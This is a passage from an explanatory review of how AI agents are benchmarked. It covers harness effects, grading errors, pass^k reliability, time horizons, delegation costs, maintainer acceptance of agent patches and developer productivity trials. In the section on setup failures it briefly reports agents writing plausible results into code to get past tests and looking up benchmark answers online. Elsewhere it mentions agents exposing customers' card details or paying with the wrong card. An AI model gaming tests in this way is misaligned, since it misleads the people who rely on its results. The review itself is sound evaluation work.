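| Average | 62.5% | 61.9% | 61.4% | 58.8% | 58.7% |

Across the 18 models that ran in all five harnesses, the harness averages ranged from 42.2% to 44.7%. Individual models varied more, with a median gap of 8.3 points between a model's best and worst harness. The averages hide this variation because a harness that raises one model's score can lower another's. The differences between models were far larger, with a median gap of 47.9 points between the best and worst model in the same harness.

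Among the five leading models in the table, however, the choice of harness mattered about as much as the choice of model. The median gap was 9.6 points between harnesses and 7.9 points between models. Three of the models each lead in at least one harness. Some of these leads are less than a point and could easily disappear in a rerun, but Claude Fable 5.2 leads by more than six points in Claude Code. All five OpenAI models in the study, including two weaker ones, scored lowest in Claude Code, which is Anthropic's harness. Anthropic's models did not consistently score highest there.

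The 62.5% is also an average over three settings for how much the model reasons. GPT-6.2 Astra, fourth in the table, reached 70.0% in Pi at its highest setting. A product built on that combination would perform much better than the headline figure suggests.

The strict pass rule, by contrast, can make the score understate how often users would be satisfied. In one task, the user wants a restaurant for a group dinner and a note naming the files that determined the budget and timing. Of 846 attempts, 828 chose the right restaurant but only 220 passed, and 518 failed solely because they did not name the required files. These failures are real because the user asked for the names, but many people would still have been happy with the dinner. Across the whole benchmark, 48% of attempts met every correctness check and 43% passed. Unmet safety checks account for nearly all the difference.

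GPT-6.1 Sol, one of the leading models tested, graded those 90 tasks. In a sample of individual checks, human annotators agreed with 186 of its 198 passes but only 64 of its 80 fails. A single wrong fail can make a whole attempt fail, so the scores may be somewhat low.

### Failures that come from the setup

A model can fail because the software around it broke. In ShellBench, Meta's model Muse Wonder Full scored 56.0% in the Pi harness and 38.1% in Claude Code. It failed every check in 18.9% of its Claude Code attempts and in none of its Pi attempts. Koc and colleagues treat failing every check as a sign that the agent delivered nothing. If those attempts had succeeded as often as the others, the Claude Code score would have been about 47%, closing half the gap. The published data do not show whether the model, the harness or the computers running them caused these failures.

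Kapoor and colleagues looked for such causes by having a language model search 1,634 agent logs (step-by-step records of each run) from three benchmarks, and they checked a sample by hand. In roughly 40% of failed tasks, the agent had met at least one obstacle outside its control, such as a crashing browser or a missing file. The obstacle may not have caused the failure in every case, since agents sometimes recover. Agents that corrected a mistake partway through were 1.5 to 4 times as likely to succeed.

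Some harnesses gave agents instructions that conflicted with the benchmark's. In AssistantBench, a set of web research questions, the agent is supposed to return an empty answer if it cannot find the information, but the harness instructions were to return an answer and mark it as unsuccessful. Some models therefore explained why they had not answered, and the grader counted the explanation as a wrong answer.

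Errors in a harness can raise scores too. One harness for τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark, gave the model worked examples that included tasks from the test. Kapoor and colleagues found this only after paying for the runs, and discarded the results. They also found eight cases in which agents had located the answers to AssistantBench questions online. In several other cases, agents wrote plausible results into their code to get past the tests.

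The logs also show differences between failures that a pass rate does not capture. An agent that declines to answer and one that exposes a customer's credit card details both score zero. In flight-booking tasks, some agents paid with the wrong card. For a business, a harmful failure of this kind could cost more than many successes are worth.

Two people who test a model under the same name a month apart may be testing different models. Kapoor and colleagues report that some companies replace the model behind a name without notice, and that intermediaries may serve a compressed version of it.

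### Effort, time and money

Many current models have a setting for reasoning effort, which controls how much text they produce while working out what to do. Kapoor and colleagues compared higher and lower effort in 36 combinations of model, harness and benchmark. In 21 of them, higher effort gave equal or lower accuracy. That is close to what one would expect if effort made no difference, particularly with ties included and one run per setting, so it does not show that extra reasoning does harm, as is sometimes claimed. The "high" setting for the Claude models was also only 4,096 tokens, or roughly 3,000 words.

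Those models were from 2025, but 18 of the 19 newer ones in ShellBench scored higher at their highest effort than at their lowest. Claude Sonnet 5.5, for example, rose from 29.8% to 48.9%. The exception was Gemini 4 Carbon, which fell from 60.4% to 56.3%.

Reasoning effort also changed the ranking. At the lowest setting, Gemini 4 Carbon was second and GPT-6.2 Astra was fifth, ten points behind. At the highest, GPT-6.2 Astra was first with 66.4% and Gemini was sixth. A leaderboard that tests every model at one setting would show a buyer only one of these rankings. The setting labels also aren't equivalent across developers, since "high" may mean much more reasoning for one model than for another.

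Time limits have a similar effect. In Arjmandi's study, 81 runs hit the limit, and 22 had already produced a patch that passed the tests. In these runs, the agents were still checking or tidying their work, or had not recognised that they were done. Whether to count these runs as successes depends on what the buyer needs. A programmer watching the screen could have taken the patch, but an automated system waiting for the agent to finish would have received nothing.

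Harnesses differ far more in token use than in accuracy. Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models in three harnesses on 50 command-line tasks. For the same model, pass rates differed by at most 8 percentage points, but tokens used per solved task differed by up to a factor of 40. Liu and Han found smaller differences in cost, ranging from under 10% to a factor of three or four, depending on the model.

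Higher spending often did not improve scores. On eight of Kapoor and colleagues' nine benchmarks, cheaper agents, alone or in combination, did at least as well as the most expensive one. In ShellBench, GPT-6 Astra cost an estimated $1.94 per attempt in OpenClaw and $0.60 in Pi, where it also scored higher. GPT-6.1 Sol averaged $0.19 per attempt, and its pass rate was only 1.1 points below GPT-6 Astra's. Dividing cost by pass rate gives about $0.31 per successful attempt for GPT-6.1 Sol and $1.76 for GPT-6 Astra. These figures exclude the cost of checking which attempts succeeded, which could easily outweigh the difference for a buyer who has to check everything by hand.

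### A handful of files or a whole company

Designers of most workplace benchmarks choose a task and then assemble the files it needs, whereas an employee has to work out what matters among everything the company has accumulated. *WorkWorlds* (Hua and Lian, 2026) measured how much this difference affects scores.

Researchers rebuilt a pharmaceutical company from records donated by a real one, with staff roles, access permissions and a history. Two experts with over ten years in the industry wrote eight tasks based on events there, such as auditing a change of supplier. Each expert also picked the files an agent would need for each task, as a benchmark designer would. They typically chose nine files, while an employee in some roles could see 775.

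Three agents then did every task in both settings, for a total of 192 runs. They passed 76.7% of the individual checks on their work when given the experts' selection and 68.0% when given everything the employee could see. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 1.0 to 15.6 points, so an effect is likely but its size is uncertain.

Nearly all of the drop came from agents failing to find the right files. Out of 864 checks in each setting, 175 failed in the whole-company setting because the agent never read the evidence it needed, against 63 with the tailored files. When agents did find the evidence, they passed 84.2% of checks in the whole-company setting and 82.7% with the tailored files, so the extra documents did not seem to confuse them. Agents in the whole-company setting also read nearly twice as many files per run as they searched for the evidence.

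Tailoring can also make a task harder. On a task about defending a validation study, agents scored 13 points lower with the experts' files, although they found the listed evidence equally often. Hua and Lian suggest that the experts left out related records that help explain the evidence. In another task, one expert initially omitted a document that all 14 checks depended on. The researchers caught the omission before the runs, but it might have remained in a benchmark with a single designer and no such review.

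Switching between the two experts' file selections changed a task's pass rate by an average of 6.6 points. Hua and Lian attribute this to differences in judgment, but some of it must be chance. The experts chose identical files for three of the eight tasks, yet the pass rates on those tasks still differed by at least 1.2 points. With only six runs per selection on each task, random variation could account for a fair part of the average difference.

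The study covers one company and eight tasks, and nobody changed files while the agents worked, though colleagues would in practice. Each model also ran in a different harness, so the gaps between agents cannot be attributed to the models alone.

### Why rankings hold up better than levels

In both settings of the WorkWorlds experiment, Claude Opus 5 came first, Grok 4.6 second and GPT-5.6 Sol third. But Grok gained twice as much from the tailored files as the other two agents did, which cut Opus's lead over it from 14.2 points to 7.7. Someone who used only the tailored scores would have picked the right agent but underestimated its lead over Grok by almost half.

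Ndzomga found the same pattern on a larger scale, using results from eight benchmarks and 33 harnesses. The aim was to save money by running an agent on only some of a benchmark's tasks and using those results, along with earlier agents' results, to predict its full score. When some of the earlier agents had the same harness, the predictions had a rank correlation of 0.95 with the true order and an R² of 0.90. R² measures how close the predicted scores are to the real ones, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average for every agent. When the harness was new, R² fell to 0.65, but the rank correlation was still 0.92 and about 90% of pairs of agents remained in the right order.

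For example, suppose three agents have true scores of 30%, 50% and 70%, and a change of harness leads to predictions of 40%, 60% and 80%. The predictions rank the agents correctly, so the rank correlation is 1, but each is 10 points too high, which lowers R² to about 0.63.

The order holds in this example because the change treats all agents alike. Ndzomga did not test whether the same models keep their order when they move from one harness to another. In ShellBench's results, ranking the 18 models separately in each harness gives correlations between 0.89 and 0.98 for every pair of harnesses. The broad order is therefore very stable, partly because the models' average scores range widely, from 18.8% to 62.5%. Near the top, where the scores are close, the order depends on the harness and the effort setting, so a buyer can rely on rankings to shortlist models but not to choose among the top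 three.

Because rankings are stable, they can be produced at lower cost. Ndzomga recommends testing new agents only on tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents solved, because a task that every agent passes or every agent fails doesn't help rank them. If a share *p* of agents solves a task, the information it gives about their relative ability is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), which is highest when *p* is one half. This method cut the number of tasks by 44% to 70% with little change in the rankings. The savings could fund repeat runs or tests with more harnesses, but the reduced set can't be used to measure an agent's absolute ability.

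### Errors in both directions

Agents score higher in a tidy environment because someone has already done part of the job. In the WorkWorlds experiment, that help raised scores by 8.7 points, and by 27 points on the supplier audit, where the evidence was hardest to find. Tasks that come with the right files attached may overstate performance by similar amounts when the real work includes finding those files.

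A fixed, plain harness is the fairest way to compare models, but it can understate how well a commercial agent would do. A company selling an agent will give it tools for the job, a way to keep track of long tasks and instructions written by people who know the field. The specialised harnesses in Kapoor and colleagues' study, and the better handling of old results in Lewis's, show that such changes can raise scores without changing the model. They don't always help, however. Dickson reports that the most elaborate of the three coding harnesses in the Shandong University study did no better than the most minimal one, within a margin of five points. A harness may have little to add in ordinary code repair, because a capable model with a command line already has most of what it needs.

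Both errors can affect the same agent. Hua and Lian calculated that if their agents had found evidence as often in the whole company as in the tailored folders, they would have passed 78.4% of the whole-company checks, about ten points more than they did. A firm with a good search tool for its own records might recover much of that difference, which would make the tailored score a reasonable forecast. For a firm that gives the agent only a shared drive, 68% is the better guess.

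## From one successful attempt to dependable use

A firm may know roughly what share of its tasks an agent will complete without knowing whether the agent will fail the same tasks every time or different ones each day. Most benchmarks run each task only once, so they can't distinguish between the two cases.

### Two agents that both score 80%

Suppose two agents attempt the same ten tasks many times. The first always solves eight of them and never solves the other two, while the second solves each task on 80% of its attempts. Both average 80%, and their results could look identical after one run of each task.

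The two agents differ on pass^k, the chance that an agent solves the same task on all of *k* independent attempts, averaged over the tasks. *τ-bench* (2024), the paper behind the customer-service benchmark, introduced this measure for work where an agent must handle the same request correctly every time. The first agent has a pass^8 of 80%, because it always succeeds on eight tasks in ten. The second has a pass^8 of 0.8^8, or 17%.

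An older and similarly named measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. The order reverses on pass@8, where the first agent scores 80% and the second scores more than 99.9%. If a test that is reliable and easy to run can pick out the successful attempt, as is sometimes possible in programming, the erratic second agent is the better choice.

To estimate pass^k, researchers run each task *n* times, where *n* is at least *k*, and count the successes, *c*. The estimate for that task is

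C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs out of *n*. The formula gives the share of all possible groups of *k* runs in which every run succeeded. If an agent succeeds in four runs out of five, then four of the ten possible groups of three contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^3 is 40%. Cubing the observed 80% gives 51%, and that shortcut is too high on average.

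An agent's average score *a* limits its pass^k to between *a*^k and *a*. At an average of 80%, pass^8 can be anywhere from 17% to 80%, but at 99% it has to be between 92% and 99%. Repeated runs therefore add much more information about a middling agent than about a nearly perfect one.

Real agents tend to fall between the extremes. *CORE-Bench* (2024) reports that an early agent built on GPT-4o solved 22.2% of the benchmark's hard tasks on a single attempt and 8.9% on all three of three attempts. If the agent had been equally likely to solve every task, it would have solved about 1.1% on all three. *SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts customer-service tasks to Southeast Asian languages, measures consistency by dividing pass^k by the single-run score. For the *CORE-Bench* agent, that ratio is 0.40.

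GPT-5 showed a similar mixture on METR's tasks near the model's time horizon. It always solved about a third of them and never solved another third. If it solved each remaining task half the time, it would average 50% on single runs, and its pass^8 would be about 33%. More repetitions would barely lower that figure, because it would still solve the same third of tasks every time.

Pass^k measures repeated attempts at the same task, but a firm usually has a stream of different ones. Out of 100 new tasks, both of the 80% agents should complete about 80. The first agent has an advantage because its failures follow a pattern, so the firm can learn which kinds of task the agent can't do and give those to a person.

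Repeated runs also help a firm decide whether to install an update. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) sorts tasks by whether the agent solves them in every run, then uses McNemar's test to compare how many tasks became dependable after a change with how many stopped being dependable. An update that gains twenty dependable tasks and loses ten has the same net effect on pass^n as one that gains ten and loses none, but the first would break work that a customer already relies on.

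### Errors over many steps

An agent has many chances to go wrong in a long task. If a task has eight steps, the agent gets each one right 90% of the time, and one mistake ruins the result, it will finish correctly 43% of the time (0.9^8). With twenty steps, that falls to 12%. To complete all eight steps correctly 90% of the time, it would need to get each step right 98.7% of the time.

That calculation assumes the agent never repairs a mistake. Suppose it notices 80% of its bad steps and redoes each of those once, again with a 90% chance of getting it right. Each step then succeeds 97.2% of the time (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.9), and the eight-step task succeeds 80% of the time, almost double the rate without repairs, even though the agent is no better at getting a step right on the first try. Consistent with this, Kapoor and colleagues found that agents that corrected a mistake partway through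 were much more likely to succeed.

Agents recover more easily from errors they can detect and undo. A failed command usually prints a message, and a programming agent can undo a bad edit. But an agent gets no such message when it misreads a request, and it may be unable to reverse a refund to the wrong customer. Agents may therefore recover much better in software, where most benchmarks are, than in other work.

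The simple product can also overestimate success, because an agent's steps may become less reliable as the task goes on. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of 27 papers on how agents fail, cites a 2025 study of web agents that succeeded on 40% to 50% of short tasks but on fewer than 10% when the same tasks came inside a long interaction history. The information the agents needed was still in their context window. They failed mostly because they lost track of the goal and got stuck in loops.

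An agent can be good at the parts of a job and still fail at the whole. In a 2024 test of travel planning, GPT-4 often met individual requirements but produced an acceptable complete itinerary only 0.6% of the time. Later systems reached about 65% by combining reasoning models with separate programs that checked the plans. Much of the evidence that Albayaydh and colleagues collected comes from older models, so its figures for these drops are probably out of date.

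### 50% and 80% time horizons

Time horizons provide a rough check on the compounding model. If errors occurred at a constant rate per minute of human working time, an agent with a 50% horizon of *h* would complete a task of length *t* with probability 0.5^(*t*/*h*). Its 80% horizon would then be 0.32 × *h*, about a third as long.

The measured gap is wider. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), on the discussion site LessWrong, collects METR's figures for two 2025 models. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, a ratio of 0.18. For o3, the figures were 1 hour 32 minutes and 20 minutes, a ratio of 0.22. The gap is probably wider because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. An agent fails some short tasks for reasons unrelated to their length, which lowers the 80% horizon, and completes some long ones, which raises the 50% horizon.

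By November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues put the 50% horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. METR reports that the trends in the 50% and 80% horizons are very similar. If the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon is still between GPT-5's and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's (roughly one-quarter), a 50% horizon of 27 hours would imply an 80% horizon of about five to seven hours.

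That estimate is imprecise because the horizons are uncertain. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. For Claude Opus 4.6 it was about 12 hours, and *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The intervals are wide because METR had few long tasks. The enlarged task set it released in January had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and researchers had measured human times for only five of them (METR, 2026).

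The 80% horizon is also less of a separate measurement than it looks. METR fits a curve with only two parameters, so results on the hardest tasks affect the whole curve. In a note for METR (2026), one of the method's main authors points out that getting better at very long tasks can lower a model's 80% horizon.

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, a critique of how people read METR's graph, Marcus objects that 50% is a low bar and that the graph therefore does not address reliability at all. He adds that even a model that exhausts METR's tasks at the 50% level has plenty of room to improve at 80%, and more at 95%. That is a fair warning about what to hand over to an agent today. But GPT-5's 50% and 80% horizons differ by a factor of about 5.5. If the 80% horizon follows the same trend at a lower level, then at the recent pace of one doubling every 3.6 months, it would reach a given length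 about nine months after the 50% horizon did.

Nobody knows whether the same holds at 99%. For GPT-5, extending METR's type of curve through the two published points gives a 99% horizon of about half a minute, while assuming a constant error rate gives two minutes. The METR note estimates that measuring a 99% horizon properly would take around 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task lengths. An agent that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of 300 straight successes, so it takes at least about that many to show that an agent fails less than 1% of the time. The share of faulty tasks would also have to be far below 1%. If broken tasks capped every score at 98%, every model's estimated 99% horizon would be zero.

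### Reliability has risen less than accuracy

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measured whether an agent behaves the same way twice, handles a reworded request and detects its own errors, none of which time horizons show. It used twelve measures, grouped under four dimensions of reliability borrowed from fields such as aviation and nuclear power.

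| Dimension | How they tested it | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Five identical runs of each task | Low for every model, with little improvement |
| Robustness | Reworded instructions, tool faults and altered data formats | Most models coped with faults and formats, but many still stumbled on rewording |
| Predictability | The agent rated its confidence after each task | Confidence matched success rates better in recent models, but did not always separate good results from bad |
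| Safety | Another model looked for broken rules and rated the harm | Fewer violations in the newest models; wrong charges and refunds were the most common |

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The newest included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The models worked on 165 general-assistant tasks from GAIA, which involve web browsing and files, and on 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. The researchers left out the other 24 airline tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in them. Those errors would have distorted the reliability measures as well as the scores, because an agent that is right and confident looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong.

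Rabanser and colleagues define an agent's outcome consistency on a task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs in which it solves the task, and then average over the tasks. The value for a task is 1 if every run ends the same way and 0 if the agent succeeds in exactly half of them. Of the two agents that score 80%, the one that always fails the same tasks gets 1 and the erratic one gets 0.36. With only five runs per task, chance would raise the erratic agent's measured value to about 0.49 on average. An agent that failed every run of every task would also get 1, so the measure means little without the pass rate.

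Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose substantially but the overall reliability score rose only slightly. The reliability gain was moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models vary more from run to run because they have more ways of solving a task.

The way the overall score is calculated explains some of this. It is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, with safety reported separately. Only a ninth of it measures whether repeated runs end the same way. Another two-ninths measures whether the agent takes similar steps and uses similar resources each time, and many buyers don't care how an agent reaches the right answer. A further two-ninths measures how well the agent tolerates tool faults and format changes. Most models were already near the maximum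 there, so that part had little room to rise.

Outcome consistency is also meant to be independent of accuracy, so it can stay the same while users get dependable results more often. If an agent solves the same 60 of 100 tasks every time and its successor solves the same 90 every time, both have an outcome consistency of 1, but pass^8 rises from 60% to 90%.

Still, outcome consistency was low for every model when measured separately, so the main finding doesn't depend only on the weights. Another weakness of the comparison over time is that the models ran at different settings. Where possible, the researchers removed one source of randomness by setting "temperature", which controls how varied a model's output is, to zero. Reasoning models, which include most of the newer ones, don't allow this, so they ran at their developers' default settings. Some of the newer models' inconsistency may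 come from that difference.

Rabanser and colleagues defend measuring reliability against the objection that a sufficiently capable agent would also be reliable. They accept this for an agent that never fails, but reply that current agents are far from that on realistic tasks. The limits on pass^k support their reply. An agent that averages 99% has to be fairly consistent, but the best average in ShellBench's assistant tasks, 62.5%, is compatible with a pass^8 anywhere from 2% to 62.5%.

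The study's models are older than the current leaders. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested those two models and four others on real tasks from Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, although Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra lead Epoch's index of AI capability. The test measured quality, not consistency, so it doesn't show whether the gap between accuracy and reliability has narrowed since mid-2026.

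### When delegation pays

How reliable an agent has to be depends on what happens when it fails. Suppose a finished task is worth 100 to a firm and a run of the agent costs 5. The units could be dollars, and all the numbers here are illustrative. If a person checks every result at a cost of 20, and a failed attempt is simply thrown away, the average gain per task at success rate *p* is

100*p* − 5 − 20

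which is positive when *p* is above 25%. If nobody checks, and each undetected failure costs 1,000, the average gain is

100*p* − 1,000(1 − *p*) − 5

which is positive only when *p* is above about 91%.

| Success rate | Average gain with a check | Average gain without a check |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0 | −730 |
| 60% | 35 | −345 |
| 88% | 63 | −37 |
| 93% | 68 | 18 |
| 98% | 73 | 73 |
| 99% | 74 | 84 |

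An agent with an 88% success rate would lead many leaderboards but still lose the firm an average of 37 on each unchecked task. Raising the rate to 93% turns that loss into a gain of 18. With a check in place, the same improvement adds only 5, because each percentage point of success is worth 1 with a check and 11 without. A small improvement on a benchmark can therefore make an unattended product viable, while people who review the agent's work hardly notice the difference.

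A check costs 20 and prevents an expected loss of 1,000(1 − *p*), so it is worth paying for whenever the agent fails more than 2% of the time. When the success rate is between 91% and 98%, the firm makes money without checks but would make more with them. The rise from 88% to 93% therefore opens a market mainly where checking is impractical, for example when a customer expects an answer within seconds.

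If an undetected failure costs 10,000 instead, the threshold for unchecked work rises from 91% to 99%. According to the METR note, tasks where failures are costly and hard to detect need a success rate of 98% or more before automation is worthwhile. Rabanser and colleagues describe one such case, in which Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after he had travelled, and a tribunal ordered the airline to pay damages. They also observe that programmers widely adopted coding assistants despite uneven reliability, because a person reviews the code before it takes effect.

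The 25% threshold for checked work is also sensitive to two assumptions. The first is that the reviewer catches every failure. If one failure in ten gets through, each failed attempt costs another 100 on average, and the threshold rises to 62.5%. The second is that nobody would otherwise do the job. If an employee would do it for 60 whenever the agent failed, the threshold would be 42%.

These costs also change as agents take on longer tasks. The METR note warns that an agent that needs half as many human interventions may fail in more complicated ways, so that each intervention takes more work. If a firm moved from one-hour to ten-hour tasks, its success rate could hold steady while the cost of each check rose from 20 to 150.

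Consistency matters here if it helps the firm decide which tasks to delegate. If the firm used either of the agents that score 80% on every task without checking the results, it would lose 125 per task on average. But if it can recognise the eight kinds of task that the first agent always solves and send it only those, it gains 95 on each task. It can't do this with the second agent, because there is no kind of task that agent always solves.

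An agent that can identify which of its results are likely to be wrong offers a similar advantage. Suppose an agent completes 88 tasks out of 100 and the firm has time to check only ten results. If the firm checks ten at random, it will catch about one failure and lose an average of 27 per task. If it instead checks the ten results the agent rates as least certain, and these include six of the twelve failures, it will gain an average of 21 per task, even though the agent's success rate is still 88%. Rabanser and colleagues found that this ability to separate good results from bad had generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models were worse at it.

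A benchmark has to be quite precise to show which side of a threshold an agent is on. With 100 tasks and a score of 90%, the margin of error is about six points, so the true rate could easily be 88% or 93%. Grading errors can also put an agent on the wrong side of the threshold, however many tasks the benchmark has. If five points of a 93% score are false passes, the true rate is 88%, and the firm loses 37 per unchecked task instead of gaining the 18 it expected.

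## From a passed test to accepted work and time saved

A patch that passes a benchmark's tests is useful to the person who wanted it only if a maintainer accepts it, handling it takes less time than writing the fix by hand, and, in most cases, it becomes part of a product that people use. Researchers have measured what happens at each of these steps, but they studied different agents and developers each time, so the losses can't be multiplied together. Each study still gives some idea of whether the agent or something else is responsible for the loss.

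### Would a maintainer merge it?

In March 2026, METR published a comparison of benchmark grades with maintainers' decisions. It recruited four active maintainers from three of the twelve projects in SWE-bench Verified: two from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, and one each from the documentation tool Sphinx and the testing tool pytest. The three projects supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. All but 31 of the patches had passed the benchmark's tests.

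The researchers uploaded each patch to a private copy of the project as it stood when the issue was open. They asked the maintainers to accept it or request changes, as they normally would, without telling them whether a person or a model had written it, though some may have guessed from the style. The maintainers couldn't run the project's usual automatic checks, so the researchers told them that the patches had passed a set of tests. The researchers also asked them to overlook missing tests, which projects normally expect contributors to write, so the review was lenient in that respect.

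METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the benchmark's tests, but OpenAI's audit showed that hidden tests reject some valid patches. Maintainers reviewed a small set of failed patches covering 27 tasks and found a valid patch for only one task. Correcting for errors at that rate barely changed the results, although the researchers had not chosen those patches at random.

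Reviewers are also inconsistent, and projects change their standards over time, so a rejection doesn't prove that a patch is bad. To allow for this, the researchers had the maintainers review 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted 68% of them, so the researchers divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. If maintainers accept a model's patches on 34% of tasks, its normalised score is 50%, or half the human rate.

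On average, the normalised acceptance rate was 24.2 percentage points below the benchmark score, with a standard error of 2.7 points, which suggests a gap between 19 and 30 points. Before normalisation, the gap was 34.9 points. These two gaps imply that the average model passed the tests on about 57.6% of tasks and satisfied a maintainer on about 22.7%, or 33.4% after normalisation (dividing by 0.68).

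### How much of the gap lies in the patches

Normalising removes 10.7 of the 34.9 points, so roughly 30% of the raw shortfall comes from reviewers who would also turn down some good human work, and the other 70% comes from the patches. This split is uncertain because the 68% is based on only 47 human patches and has a margin of error of about 13 points. The normalised gap would be about 16 points if the true figure were 55%, and about 30 if it were 81%. METR's standard error does not include this uncertainty.

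The comparison also favoured the human patches. The people who wrote them had usually been able to revise them after comments from reviewers, while each agent got one attempt and no feedback. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the human patches, since their own projects had merged them. METR therefore does not claim that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable patches, and thinks that better instructions or a round of comments might fix many of the problems.

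The maintainers also estimated how close each patch was to something they could merge. Counting every patch rated above 80% as a success reduced the raw gap from 34.9 points to 23.8. So about a third of the gap consisted of near misses, which a short exchange with a reviewer might have fixed, while the rest came from patches that needed more substantial work. Some of the near misses would overlap with the share of the gap due to strict reviewing, since maintainers also rejected human patches that they considered almost ready.

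The researchers sorted the rejections by their main reason. The mildest was code quality, which covered patches that were long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. Other patches fixed the issue but broke something else, and the worst did not fix the issue. The last two kinds are false passes, which better tests could in principle catch. Repairing the benchmark would not close the part of the gap caused by code quality, because the tests were never meant to check it.

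Changing the standard of success had an even larger effect on time horizons. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes when success meant passing the tests, but only about 8 minutes when maintainers judged the work. The size of the ratio is unreliable because SWE-bench Verified has few very short or very long tasks, so the researchers had to extrapolate. Still, a forecaster would be badly wrong to treat 50 minutes as the length of task for which an agent can produce mergeable work.

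### Milder failures behind a flat pass rate

Claude Opus 4 passed the tests on 60 of the 95 tasks, compared with 51 for its predecessor in the study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The share of patches that maintainers would accept hardly changed, because many of the patches that newly passed the tests still fell short, though only on code quality. A developer willing to tidy up the code would have found Opus 4 a real improvement, but pass-or-fail measures such as the acceptance rate don't capture partial progress.

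From Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, acceptances rose a lot, but so did the number of patches that passed the tests without properly fixing the issue. The change from Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved code quality. GPT-5 passed the tests about as often as those two models, on 61 tasks, but its code quality was substantially worse.

Across the five models, acceptances rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than benchmark scores. This is weak evidence of a growing gap, because the standard error is 5.5 points and the difference is not statistically significant at the usual threshold. Among models that were the best available when released, the difference shrinks to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is no evidence of a growing gap. In scikit-learn, the estimate is reversed, with acceptances rising faster than benchmark scores. Researchers still dispute whether merge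 rates have stopped rising.

The newest model in the study came out in 2025, and all five models used the same harness. A current agent would probably do better on the same tasks, so 24 points is not a reliable estimate of today's gap. But the reason for the gap remains, because the tests still don't measure whether code is readable or follows a project's conventions.

### Does the agent save time?

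Acceptance is also not enough to make an agent worth using, because a developer may spend longer instructing it and checking its work than doing the job by hand. The best way to measure this is a randomised trial. METR (2026) describes one that it ran between February and June 2025 with experienced open-source developers working on their own projects. The developers listed tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly chose whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39%).

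The result surprised many people, including the researchers, because the best models of that time could resolve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified by themselves. The maintainer study makes it somewhat less surprising, since many of those resolved issues would have needed more work. The developers were also already fast. When METR timed repairs to its own code, it found that people who maintain a project can be many times faster than capable outsiders. An agent that saves an outsider an hour may therefore save a maintainer only a few minutes.

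Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) combined earlier trials at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company, in which a random subset of the 4,867 developers got a tool that suggests code as they type. Developers with the tool completed 26% more tasks, with a standard error of 10 percentage points, and less experienced developers gained more. This is compatible with METR's result, because the developers in the company trials were ordinary staff and those in METR's were experts working in code they knew well. Both results are now dated, because the tool in the company trials only completed code and the models in METR's trial are almost two years old.

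### When developers refuse to work without AI

METR started a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. This time the original developers took 18% less time with AI, and the new ones took 4% less. The confidence intervals ran from 38% less to 9% more for the original group, and from 15% less to 9% more for the new one, so both results are consistent with no effect.

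METR concluded that these numbers were probably too low, because the developers who expected the most from AI were avoiding the experiment. Some would not take part if it meant doing half their work without AI. Among those who did, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer said they avoided issues that AI could finish in two hours but would otherwise take 20. The researchers had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

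Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take the same time by hand. AI saves 5% of the time on six and 75% on the other four, for an average saving of 33%. If the developer keeps those four out of the trial, the measured saving is 5%. The bias in the actual trial was probably smaller, since most developers and tasks were unaffected, but the missing tasks would be the most informative about what agents can do.

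Time had become difficult to measure. Suppose an agent works on a task for 50 minutes while the developer does something else, and the developer then spends 10 minutes checking the result. If the task would have taken 40 minutes by hand, using the agent increased the elapsed time by 50% but reduced the time the developer spent on it by 75%. Participants who ran several agents at once said they struggled to report their hours. Some developers said the quality of their code, or the amount of documentation and tests they produced, depended on whether they could use AI, so the two groups of tasks didn't always produce equivalent work. Some also never finished the tasks they had to do by hand, and one developer completed none of them.

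METR's *Progress Report* (2026) nevertheless says the new data suggest that recent models speed developers up materially. That judgment is reasonable given the interviews and the known direction of the bias, but the trial alone doesn't establish it. A trial can measure the effect of AI only if enough people are willing to work without it, and they will be harder to find as agents improve.

### Comparing two models instead

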